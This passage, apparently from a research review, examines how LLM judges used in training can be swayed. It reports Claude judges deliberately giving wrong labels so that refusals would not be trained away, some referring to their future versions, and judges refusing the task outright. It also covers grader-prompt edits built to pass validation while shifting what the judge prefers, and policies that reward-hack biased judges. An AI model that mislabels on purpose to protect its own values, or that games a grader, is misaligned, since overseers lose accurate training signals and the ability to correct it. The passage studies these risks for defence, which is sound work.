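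The 90 calls cover only 18 transcripts, and repeated calls on one transcript tend to agree, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent calls would. The gaps are too wide for the small sample to explain them, but small differences between the Claude models mean little. The rates also depend on technical settings. Opus 4.8 at first scored 50.0% in the standard condition because it often ran out of space for reasoning before giving a label. A larger allowance raised the figure to 74.4%.

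Summaries of the judges' reasoning point to the same cause as the numerical results. Several judges acknowledged that the model had refused, worked out that the correct label would train against such refusals, and chose the other label. Some Opus 4.8 judges wrote about their future versions, while others objected more generally to discouraging an AI from refusing harmful requests. A Sonnet 4.6 judge called the set-up "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself" and deliberately gave the wrong label.

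### A stricter definition and a way to decline

Lynch and colleagues tried to close the loophole with a stricter definition that counts any refusal, delay or question as non-compliance, even one made for ethical reasons and through proper channels. With the standard consequence still in place, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. The rates for the other Claude judges were between 6.7% and 23.3%, and most judges from other developers were at or near zero.

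But most of Mythos Preview's wrong labels did not become correct ones. It now gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls and a correct one in only about 18%. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable label in 34% to 48% of calls, mostly because they deliberately refused to take part. Opus 4.8 was the exception, with 92.2% correct. Anthropic's published principles for Claude permit a judge to refuse openly like this, and a developer can at least see the refusal, but it may affect the training data in the same way as a wrong label. If the pipeline drops unlabelled transcripts, any refusals in those transcripts never become negative examples, just as if the judge had labelled them compliant.

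The researchers also offered the judge a third label, for declining the task. Under the original, looser question, the Claude judges mostly used it, and none gave the correct label. They still gave the wrong label in 4.4% of calls for Mythos Preview, 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers reversed which label carried the penalty, these rates fell to 3.3% or less. These errors are the most informative in the experiment, because a judge that only wanted to avoid helping could have declined. If the judges had misunderstood the question, their errors would not have depended on which label carried the penalty.

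The effect also appeared when labelling was the last step of a longer job. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, has one model act out scenarios to test another. The researchers asked the auditing model to finish with a report and a label. Under the standard sentence, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 none. With the consequence reversed, there were no wrong labels in 30 runs. One Opus 4.6 report described the refusal accurately but labelled the model compliant.

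### How far the result carries

Judges from other developers mislabelled far less in the standard condition of the main test: 1.1% of calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. They may still be susceptible, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and did not search equally hard for subjects that might sway a GPT or Gemini judge. Every refusal also came from a Claude model. The pipelines were simulations, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Because every transcript has the same correct label, the experiment also cannot show how the sentence affects verdicts on models that followed their instructions.

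A broader test found a much smaller effect. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open models judge 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences for the model under evaluation. Low scores would lead to retraining in one version and to permanent shutdown in another. In a third, high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The researchers report that "unsafe" verdicts fell by an average of about 3 percentage points on two collections of safety tests. Their full results give smaller average drops of 2.7 points on the first collection and 0.5 on the second. The largest drop in those two collections was on subtly harmful answers, where "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

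That drop came from the version about release to millions of users, which ought to make a careful judge stricter. Unlike with the Claude judges, the direction of the shift did not follow the sentence's meaning. The study also ran each prompt only once per answer, and the judge with the largest drop had a temperature of 0.6, so random variation between runs could account for some of it. The result is weak evidence that judges understand and act on what happens to the model they grade, but the study does raise a doubt about reading a judge's reasoning as a safeguard. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 reasoning records from one judge for words about the consequences and found none, whereas the Claude judges often discussed them openly.

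### Why a change of meaning matters more for security

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can push two judges in opposite directions. When the criteria change, the text itself gives the direction, and any judge that reads well will follow it. GPT-5.6-sol was the steadiest of the five judges that Weng's group tested, with no more changed verdicts after an equivalent rewrite than after a plain repeat, but it still changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient. Switching to a stronger judge removes much of the sensitivity to accidental differences in wording, but it doesn't protect against deliberate changes to the criteria.

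Changing the stated purpose shifts verdicts less reliably than changing the criteria. It had a strong effect only when the stated consequence involved something the judge's training had led it to protect, so someone editing the prompt would need to know the judge well. Its advantage for an attacker is that the criteria stay word for word the same, so a reviewer who compares only the rubrics would find no difference.

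Even a directional shift cancels out in training if it is the same for every answer in a group, as when a judge gives them all zero. But the consequence sentence changed verdicts on one kind of answer. Suppose some of a policy's answers to a request are refusals, and an answer labeled "compliant" gets a reward of 1. Suppose also that the judge always labels obedient answers correctly, which nobody has tested. At Mythos Preview's error rates, obedient answers would average 0.72 more reward than refusals without the sentence and 0.14 more with it. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore part of the difference, but training would still discourage refusals much less than it would without the sentence.

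Even changes of this size can be hard to notice, because a judge that was too generous to begin with can move closer to human marks when its prompt becomes stricter. Habibullah and colleagues repeated their test on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, for which most of the models gave marks that were too high under the neutral prompt. The strict preamble brought seven of the 17 open models closer to the human marks, and a check of average accuracy on that exam would have made the edit look like an improvement.

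## Can an edit pass validation and still shift what the judge prefers?

An edited grader prompt can pass validation and still make a judge agree with people much less often on other data. Developers validate a prompt by counting how often the judge's verdicts match the trusted labels on a benchmark, which is a set of labelled answers. They then use the prompt on unlabelled material, where they can't run this check. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) rewrote grader prompts to exploit this gap. In their largest result, the judge's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on the benchmark and fell by 27.9 points on the other data.

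### What counts as drift

The editor in the study controls only the text of the judge's prompt. The judge, the questions and the answers stay the same, and the judge picks the better of two answers to each question. The developer validates the prompt on the benchmark domain and accepts it if accuracy there holds. The developer then uses the prompt on different data, the target domain.

Ding and colleagues call the editable text a rubric, but it is nearly the whole grader prompt, from the opening instructions to the rule for close calls. They define rubric-induced preference drift by two conditions on a new text $R'$ that replaces the original $R$:

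$$A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau$$

$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labeled as better. The first condition is that accuracy on the target falls by more than a margin $\tau$, and the second is that accuracy on the benchmark falls by no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. For example, if $\tau$ is 5 points and $\epsilon$ is 1 point, an edit that lowers target accuracy from 62% to 52% and benchmark accuracy from 73% to 72.5% meets both conditions. The definition doesn't fix $\tau$ or $\epsilon$, so even a trivial fall in target accuracy can count as drift. The size of the fall therefore matters more than whether it meets the definition.

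Both conditions can hold at once because accuracy measures only the net effect of gains and losses. Suppose an edit makes the judge favour shorter answers, which changes 200 verdicts in a benchmark set of 1,000 pairs and 200 in a target set of the same size. If the benchmark labels favour the shorter answer in half of those 200 pairs, 100 verdicts become right and 100 become wrong, so accuracy stays the same. If the target labels favour the longer answer in 150 of the 200, accuracy there falls by 10 percentage points. The developer would miss this drop because they can check only benchmark accuracy.

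### Results with one judge

To find such edits, the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompt over several rounds, while a program kept the versions that preserved accuracy on the benchmark and reduced it on the target. The judge was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, run at temperature zero with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They then measured the judge's accuracy on 1,000 new pairs from each domain.

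The helpfulness benchmark was UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers to general instructions. The targets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. For harmlessness, the researchers combined three collections with safety labels: PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and RMB, a test set for reward models.

| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Change on target (points) |
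|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Arena, real-world questions | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | −9.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | −4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, problem solving | 0.728 → 0.730 | 0.615 → 0.576 | −3.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | −27.9 |
| hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | −7.1 |
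| PKU-SafeRLHF | hh-rlhf | 0.695 → 0.703 | 0.673 → 0.641 | −3.2 |
| RMB | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.817 → 0.856 | 0.690 → 0.674 | −1.6 |

Benchmark accuracy rose in six of the seven cases and fell by 0.7 points in the other. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would probably have accepted all seven prompts and thought several were improvements. On the target, however, some of the judges did little better than guessing, which scores 0.5 on a choice between two answers. On real-world questions, Qwen3-14B beat guessing by 11.9 points with the original prompt and by 2.4 points with the altered one.

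The 27.9-point fall is much larger than the median of the seven, which is 4.6 points. The result also depends heavily on which dataset is the benchmark. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points when the developer validated on PKU-SafeRLHF and used the judge on RMB, but by only 1.6 points when the datasets were swapped. This is probably because the edit behind the large fall makes the judge much less accurate on RMB, so a developer who validated on RMB would have rejected it.

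### Transfer to other judges

For four of the seven combinations, the researchers then gave the same prompts, unchanged, to two larger judges, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3. The next table shows the change in target accuracy, in percentage points, for the deliberately altered prompts and for "unguided" ones, which a language model wrote without feedback on how the judge performed.

| Judge | Prompt | Real-world questions | Creative writing | RMB | PKU-SafeRLHF |
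|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | altered | −9.5 | −4.6 | −27.9 | −7.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | altered | −5.2 | −2.1 | −21.7 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | altered | −7.0 | −4.9 | −18.8 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | unguided | −4.7 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | unguided | +0.5 | −2.1 | −5.0 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | unguided | −1.4 | −1.1 | +3.7 | −1.4 |

The altered prompts lowered accuracy in all eight transfers, by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 12.3 for Qwen3-14B. Benchmark accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, and in one case it was badly misleading, because the prompt that raised Gemma's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF by 8.5 points lowered it on RMB by 21.7. DeepSeek-V3 is not a fully independent test, because it also wrote the altered prompts.

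Ding and colleagues repeated the whole search with a smaller judge, Gemma 3 12B, and again tried the resulting prompts on Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3. Target accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of judge and data, by between 1.1 and 21.0 points. They call the harmlessness results mixed, but only because they measured the gap between benchmark and target accuracy. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on RMB fell from 0.829 to 0.619, but because it had started far above the benchmark accuracy of 0.587, the gap shrank from 0.242 to 0.044.

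The tests of position and order showed that an ordinary rewording can push two judges in opposite directions. Here, however, four judges from three developers all lost accuracy on the same data. This suggests that the edits changed the prompt's meaning, and that an editor could prepare such a prompt without access to the developer's own judge.

### How much drift happens by accident?

The same study appears on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *When Rubrics Backfire*. That version's abstract describes the drift as a failure of ordinary prompt refinement and doesn't mention attacks. If ordinary refinement does cause drift, developers may already be causing it while trying to improve their judges.

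Criteria written in good faith can still make a judge worse. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test set for judges, from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. But a developer who validated on JudgeBench would have noticed that fall. Validation fails to detect accidental drift only if the judge's accuracy falls on the target but holds on the benchmark.

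Ding and colleagues included two comparisons, the unguided prompts in the table and a search that optimized only for benchmark accuracy. The second should separate targeted drift from ordinary overfitting, where a prompt fits its test data too closely and does worse elsewhere. But according to the appendix, for every method the researchers took up to 30 candidates and chose the prompt with the lowest target accuracy among those that passed on the benchmark. An honest editor would have no reason to choose that way, so neither comparison measures what honest editing usually does.

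The unguided prompts lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points. That is half the drop caused by deliberate tampering on real-world questions, but less than a tenth of the drop on RMB. Even these losses are close to the worst of up to 30 attempts. For the other two judges, whose verdicts were not used to choose the prompts, three of the eight results were gains and the average was a loss of 0.5 points. Careless rewriting can therefore lower a judge's accuracy on unseen data by a few points without showing up on the benchmark, but there is little sign that it pushes different judges the same way.

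Some developers use programs that improve prompts automatically by trying variants and learning from their scores. An honest editor who trusts such a program could still do harm if someone else has manipulated this feedback. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that such manipulation raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 48 percentage points.

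### What the altered prompts reward

The altered helpfulness prompts steer the judge towards brevity over completeness. In one example, a user asks how a startup founder at a party might mention that they help businesses promote themselves online. The first answer gives one self-introduction, while the second gives two and adds a comment on the tone of such parties. The human label marks the second answer as better, and the judge chose it too when given the original prompt. With the altered prompt, the judge treated the extra material as going beyond the request and chose the first answer.

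Under the altered harmlessness prompts, not engaging counts as the safest course. In one example, two assistants are asked whether they cheat at games. Both say no, but only one explains that cheating is unfair to others. Both answers are harmless. With the original prompt, the judge agreed with the human label and chose the answer with the explanation because it set a clearer ethical boundary. With the altered prompt, the judge chose the bare denial because it engaged less with the question. The researchers also describe a general preference for refusals and very short replies to harmless questions. Models trained on the altered labels picked up similar habits.

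These examples matter because the definition does not require a shift in a consistent direction. A judge that started choosing at random on target data would also lose accuracy there, and would meet both conditions if its benchmark accuracy held. The appendix also includes an unguided helpfulness prompt that lowered target accuracy even though it rewards depth and extra context, roughly the opposite of what the prompts found by search reward. A fall in accuracy shows that a judge agrees less with the labels, but identifying what it now prefers requires reading the prompt and the individual verdicts.

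Ding and colleagues tested whether the altered prompts were just badly written. A separate language model compared each one with the original, in shuffled order and without being told which was which. It preferred the altered prompt in all 30 runs for each of the four main combinations. The unguided prompts also won every run on helpfulness, but their win rates on the two harmlessness combinations were only 87% and 43%, counting ties as half a win.

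Each set of 30 runs compared the same two texts, so it shows that the model's opinion was stable, which is weaker evidence than 30 separate reviewers would give. The comparison instructions also favoured the altered prompts. They rewarded clear priorities and a decision procedure, and the replacement helpfulness prompts have numbered criteria and rules for close calls, while the original is a single paragraph. The instructions also rewarded helpfulness prompts that avoid a bias towards long answers and harmlessness prompts that penalise any compliance with harmful requests. Both criteria favour changes in the same direction as the drift.

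A reviewer could detect the change in preference more easily by comparing the two prompts. Ding and colleagues describe the edits as natural and say they can preserve the criteria, but the altered prompts are complete rewrites. The original helpfulness prompt lists depth, creativity and level of detail among the qualities to reward, and it tells the judge to ignore length. The altered version for real-world questions leaves all three out of its criteria, adds conciseness, and settles close calls in favour of the shorter answer. Nothing in the new version looks malicious, and many developers would welcome a judge that dislikes padding.

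### How solid are the numbers?

Chance can explain the smaller falls but not the larger ones. With 1,000 pairs in each test set, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two accuracies near 0.6 is about 4.3 points if the two measurements are independent. The true margin is probably smaller because both prompts were tested on the same pairs. Of the seven falls with Qwen3-14B, four exceed 4.3 points, although the creative writing fall, at 4.6, only just does. The falls of 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points are weak evidence on their own. But all seven changes are in the same direction, and the researchers measured them on pairs they had not used to choose the prompts, which guards against picking a prompt that was just lucky.

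The repeated baselines also indicate how noisy the results are. The paper reports the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3 with the original prompts in both transfer experiments. Each model's accuracy should be about the same in both, but the figures differ by as much as 1.3 points on target data and 2.3 points on benchmark data. With this much noise, a developer who tests on 1,000 pairs can easily miss a real loss of 2 points on the benchmark, so "accuracy held" means only that it did not fall by much.

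Errors in the labels are less of a threat to the result than they may seem. If a share $n$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = n + (1 - 2n)\,A_{\text{true}}$$

and any change in accuracy shrinks by the factor $1 - 2n$. With 20% of labels wrong, a measured fall of 9.5 points would correspond to a real fall of almost 16. Random errors therefore hide drift and do not create it.

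Systematic bias in the labels is harder to dismiss. If Arena's voters reward length for its own sake, a judge that doesn't will lose accuracy while arguably judging better. One of the paper's case studies raises this doubt. A user asks a technical question and wants a short answer. The judge with the original prompt prefers the more complete reply, while the judge with the altered prompt prefers the minimal one. Ding and colleagues count the change as drift because the minimal reply leaves out useful information, but that reply is also closer to what the user asked for. The UltraFeedback labels also came from GPT-4, though the researchers list the collection among human-preference datasets. The helpfulness tests therefore compare agreement with an older AI judge on the benchmark to agreement with website visitors on the target, and some of the difference may reflect the labellers' tastes.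 This affects how bad the drift is, but a developer who wanted the judge to predict human votes would still have one that predicts them much less well.

All four judges are modest by the standards of late 2026, and the one that produced the largest figure ran without step-by-step reasoning. Capable judges also follow changed criteria, as the tests of strict and lenient safety policies showed. A stronger judge might still weigh a demand for brevity more sensibly against what the question requires, but no one has run this experiment with a leading model.

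The most demanding assumption is that the editor has labelled target data and the developer has none. Ding and colleagues describe the editor's access to this data as limited, but their search used 1,000 labelled pairs to rewrite the prompt and another 1,000 to choose the final version. An insider could have this advantage if one team writes the grader prompt and another collects user feedback. More often, a company whose employee can obtain 2,000 labelled pairs could also use them for validation, and would then see a large fall immediately. The study doesn't show how much drift an editor could produce with 50 labelled pairs, or with none.

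An editor who only wants shorter answers may not need labels, since a few words in the prompt would probably be enough. The search adds a version of the prompt that keeps its accuracy on a particular benchmark, and a measurement of the damage elsewhere.

### Broad drift and a narrow hidden agenda

The drift in this study affects a general quality of answers, such as their length or their readiness to engage with a question. Someone who wanted to corrupt a model might want something narrower, such as a judge that favours answers recommending one company's products but otherwise behaves normally. To pass review, the prompt would have to produce that preference without mentioning the company or anything obviously connected with it. No published study appears to have shown this. The section on security threats in the survey by Chen and colleagues gives only one example of harmful rubric edits,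 the study by Ding's group.

The closest evidence concerns models that answer questions. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that never mention the task but still change what a model does. They tested models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Some of the prompts made a model pick the first option in multiple-choice tests, choose wrong answers, or return even or prime numbers for maths problems. These prompts usually worked better than directly telling the model to do the same thing.

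Judging between two answers is similar to taking a multiple-choice test, so the result shows that wording can steer a choice without stating the goal. It is still some way from showing that a grader prompt can hide an agenda. The prompts are visibly off-topic, and a reviewer would ask why they were in the grading instructions. They are also more related to their effects than the title suggests, because the prompts for wrong answers drew on themes of misdirection and those for the first option on themes of coming first. Batorski and colleagues found that the effects depend strongly on the particular model and test, whereas the broad drift carried over between judges. Finally, a preference for the first option does not depend on an answer's content, and a developer could cancel most of it by showing each pair in both orders.

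Other research has studied narrow preferences in judges but introduced them openly. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to the answers, such as the author's supposed gender or whether a person, an expert or a language model wrote the text. It measured whether the verdict changed and whether the judge's written reasoning acknowledged the label's influence. The labels accompany the answers, so an editor who controls only the grader prompt could not add them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built known biases into a judge to study how a policy discovers and exploits them during training. It did not test whether a biased prompt could pass for an ordinary one.

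The sentence about consequences that Lynch's group added to a judge's prompt comes closer in one respect, because it contained no instruction to give wrong labels. But it relied on the Claude judges' own reluctance to penalise certain refusals, so an editor could not have used it to promote a product.

Validation would do little to stop a narrow edit, such as one that favours a single company, if someone found one. Suppose the company comes up in 5 of 1,000 benchmark pairs. Reversing all five verdicts would change accuracy by at most half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Writing such an edit would be harder than getting it past validation, because the text would have to make the judge favour the company without a careful reader finding that preference in it.

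## Does a shift in the grader reach the model trained on it?

A consistent shift in a grader's verdicts can change the model trained on them, and in several experiments it has. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. The effect on the model depends partly on the size of the shift and partly on what it rewards. Training can make a rewarded feature common if the policy sometimes produces it by chance, but it can't reinforce a feature the policy never produces.

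### The arithmetic of a small bonus

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The policy that strikes the best balance is

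$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an edited grader prompt adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of every answer with some feature, such as a closing word of reassurance. The bonus multiplies the probability of each of these answers by $e^{b/\beta}$ relative to all the others, so

$$\text{odds with the bonus} = e^{b/\beta} \times \text{odds without it}$$

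The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. A judge that wrongly credits a criterion carrying a tenth of a rubric's weight gives a bonus of $b = 0.1$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises a feature's frequency from 1% of answers to 6.9%. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the same bonus raises it to 60%. Only the ratio of $b$ to $\beta$ matters, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy move further from its starting point also increases the effect of a small bias.

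Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum, with choices in place of scores. Suppose two answers differ only in the feature, and the judge picks the one that has it with probability $q$. At the optimum, the odds of the feature rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a judge that favours the feature 60% of the time instead of 50% multiplies the feature's odds by about 58, which raises its frequency from 1% of answers to 37%.

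These figures are limits, and real training usually stops well short of them. They assume that the run continues until nothing more can be gained, that the policy can produce any mix of answers, and that the bonus applies to every answer with the feature. They also ignore how long training takes. The formula gives the same factor to a feature that appears once in a million answers as to a common one, but in reinforcement learning the policy can't learn from an answer with the rare feature until it has sampled one.

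Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can make a tiny bonus matter early on, because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Take eight answers with equal rewards and add $b$ to one of them. That answer is now $\tfrac{7}{8}b$ above the mean, the standard deviation is $\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}b$, and the advantage is

$$\frac{\tfrac{7}{8}b}{\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}b} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

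The size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.001 gives the same push as one of 0.5. Software usually adds a very small constant to the divisor, however, which weakens the effect of a bonus smaller than that constant. If $k$ of the eight answers have the feature, each of those answers gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$. This advantage is largest when the feature is rare, and it falls to 1 when half the answers have the feature and to 0 when all do.

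The calculation holds only if the answers are otherwise equal. If the rewards in a group already have a standard deviation of 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 raises an answer's advantage by only about 0.44, and differences in quality will often outweigh it. A small bonus has the most influence when the judge would otherwise give the answers similar scores.

A consistent tilt becomes easier to distinguish from random error as the number of answers grows. Suppose a judge's random error on each answer is typically 0.2 and unrelated to the feature. Averaged over $n$ answers that have the feature, the error shrinks to about $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 after 100 answers and 0.002 after 10,000. A consistent tilt of 0.01 doesn't shrink, so it is half the size of the random error after 100 answers and five times its size after 10,000.

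This holds only if the errors on different answers are independent. A judge does little harm by repeating its mistake on one particular answer, but if it makes the same mistake about every answer of one kind, it is biased for or against that kind. Random errors widen the spread of rewards, which makes real differences in quality harder to detect, but they don't teach the policy anything in particular. A rewording that flips 6% of verdicts equally in both directions should slow training down, while one that flips 6% towards longer answers should produce a policy that writes longer answers.

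### Policies trained on altered labels

Ding and colleagues altered a judge's prompts in ways that kept its accuracy on one dataset but lowered it on another, and they also trained policies on the resulting labels. They had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 existing pairs of answers from each domain twice, once under the original prompt and once under the altered one. They then trained copies of the same model on the two sets of labels by direct preference optimisation, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32, so 20,000 pairs gave 625 updates.

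They tested the policies on 1,000 new prompts per domain. Each policy wrote four answers to each prompt, a separate reward model picked the best of the four, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two selected answers. The table shows how often the policy trained with the altered prompt won, for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. If the alteration had made no difference, the figures would be close to 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
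|---|---|---|---|
| benchmark domain | benchmark domain | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| target domain | target domain | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| both | benchmark domain | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| both | target domain | 43.0% | 34.1% |

All eight figures are below 50% by more than the margin of about 3 points from testing on 1,000 prompts, though that margin doesn't cover differences between training runs. Two separate reward models, Skywork for helpfulness and Beaver for harmlessness, gave similar results, with the altered policy winning around 40% of comparisons on target data. In these comparisons, the altered policy was often no better than the model before any training.

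The worst result is on the harmlessness benchmark, where the altered prompt had slightly raised the judge's accuracy. Accuracy measures how many labels are right, but a policy also learns from any pattern in the labels that changed. If those labels all favour the less engaged answer, the policy learns to engage less, even if accuracy doesn't fall. Ding and colleagues likewise point out that training depends on the judge's preferences across the training pairs, which can shift while benchmark accuracy stays much the same. Adding benchmark data to the training mix didn't help, because the judge had labelled that data using the altered prompt too.

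In one of the paper's examples, the policy trained for brevity gives a one-token answer where a short explanation would have been more useful. The researchers also describe refusals of harmless requests after training for harmlessness. They don't report how often either happens.

DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies for helpfulness under instructions that list depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, in the same words as the original grader prompt, so a policy trained to satisfy that prompt had an advantage. Because the two policies differed only in their labels, win rates this far from 50% still show that the edit affected training, but they are weaker evidence that it made the answers worse. The harmlessness comparison used different instructions, which prioritize carrying out harmless requests and so count against needless refusals.

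The study also had no control policy trained on labels from an ordinary, well-meant rewrite of the prompt, so some of the loss may have occurred with any change to the prompt. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes the behavioural drift as persistent, but it cites only this experiment as evidence.

### Reinforcement learning with a known bias

Those policies learned from a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers as it goes, so it can discover what a judge likes and produce more of it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this with a test environment named CHERRL. Two judges, both running Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, read every answer. The first scores it against the rubric from 0 to 1. The second looks only for one chosen feature and returns 1 if it finds it. The reward is

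$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, f$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $f$ is the second judge's verdict and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. Because the two parts stay separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to chase the bonus. To check the clean score, two of them graded answers from 24 points in training by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

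They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The four features were particular words or stock phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the average reward was clearly above the clean score and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers. Because the exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, they tried twelve combinations and took the most frequent result.

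| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | tone | not given | not observed |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| HealthBench | words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | format | not given | not observed |

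The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of the feature among answers with a clean score above 0.5, divided by its odds among the rest. If 2% of the good answers and 4% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.5. Within each dataset, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began.

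The likely reason is that the clean reward helps some features and hinders others. When good answers tend to contain the feature, training on quality alone makes it more common, and the bonus adds to that. When poor answers tend to contain it, the clean reward works against the bonus, and the policy takes longer to find answers that earn both. The evidence is thin, though, because there were six runs and the features also differed in how common they were initially, which would affect the timing.

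The researchers also use rarity to explain why the two remaining settings showed no exploitation. Few answers to VerInstruct's tasks end on a warm note, and few medical answers follow a rigid three-part plan. The formula for the optimum implies that a bonus of 0.5 should eventually make even a rare feature common unless $\beta$ is large. These two runs probably ended before the policy had sampled enough examples of these features, but the researchers didn't extend the runs to check.

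Some features are also harder to produce than others. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words in 100% of 300 attempts, the tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95.0% and the format in 66.0%. The format spread most slowly once exploitation had begun. Its share among top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

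A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, but by less than one might expect from the formula. With the rewarded words on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 133 for a bonus of 0.3, step 91 for 0.5 and step 70 for 1.0. With the format on VerInstruct, it began at steps 316, 301 and 262 for the same bonuses. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards probably explains part of this, because it reduces the difference between small and large bonuses.

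The format figures may overstate even this modest effect. The format's share of top-scoring answers reached 20% at about step 170 with all three bonuses. But the definition of exploitation also requires a gap between the two rewards, and a larger bonus produces that gap with fewer answers in the format. Because the share reached 20% at about the same step regardless of the bonus, it is also unclear how much of the early rise the bonus caused.

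The damage to the policy is clearer. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training on the clean reward raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. The three policies that exploited a bonus on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the starting model. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy rewarded for self-praise fell to 36.1, while the one rewarded for words and the one rewarded for tone finished slightly above the starting model, at 44.4 and 43.2.

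CHERRL uses a second judge as a stand-in for an edited grader prompt, without testing an actual edit. The second judge adds its bonus regardless of what the rubric asks for, whereas an edited prompt can affect scores only through the judge's reading of the whole text. Even the smallest bonus, 0.3, is large, at almost a third of the clean score's full range. An edit that moved scores that much for one kind of answer would be easier to notice than most of the shifts in earlier sections. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a policy responds to a consistent bias than of how large a bias someone could write into a prompt.

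### When the judge's own mistakes act as the bias

A policy can find ways to earn extra reward even when nobody has added a bonus to the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two unmodified judges, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges used the same rubrics and grader prompt. Three frontier models not used in training graded the same answers for comparison.

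Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts, by the panel's standard, and wrongly withheld credit in 6.8%. During training, the policy moved towards answers that earned undeserved credit, whereas random errors should have had little effect. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

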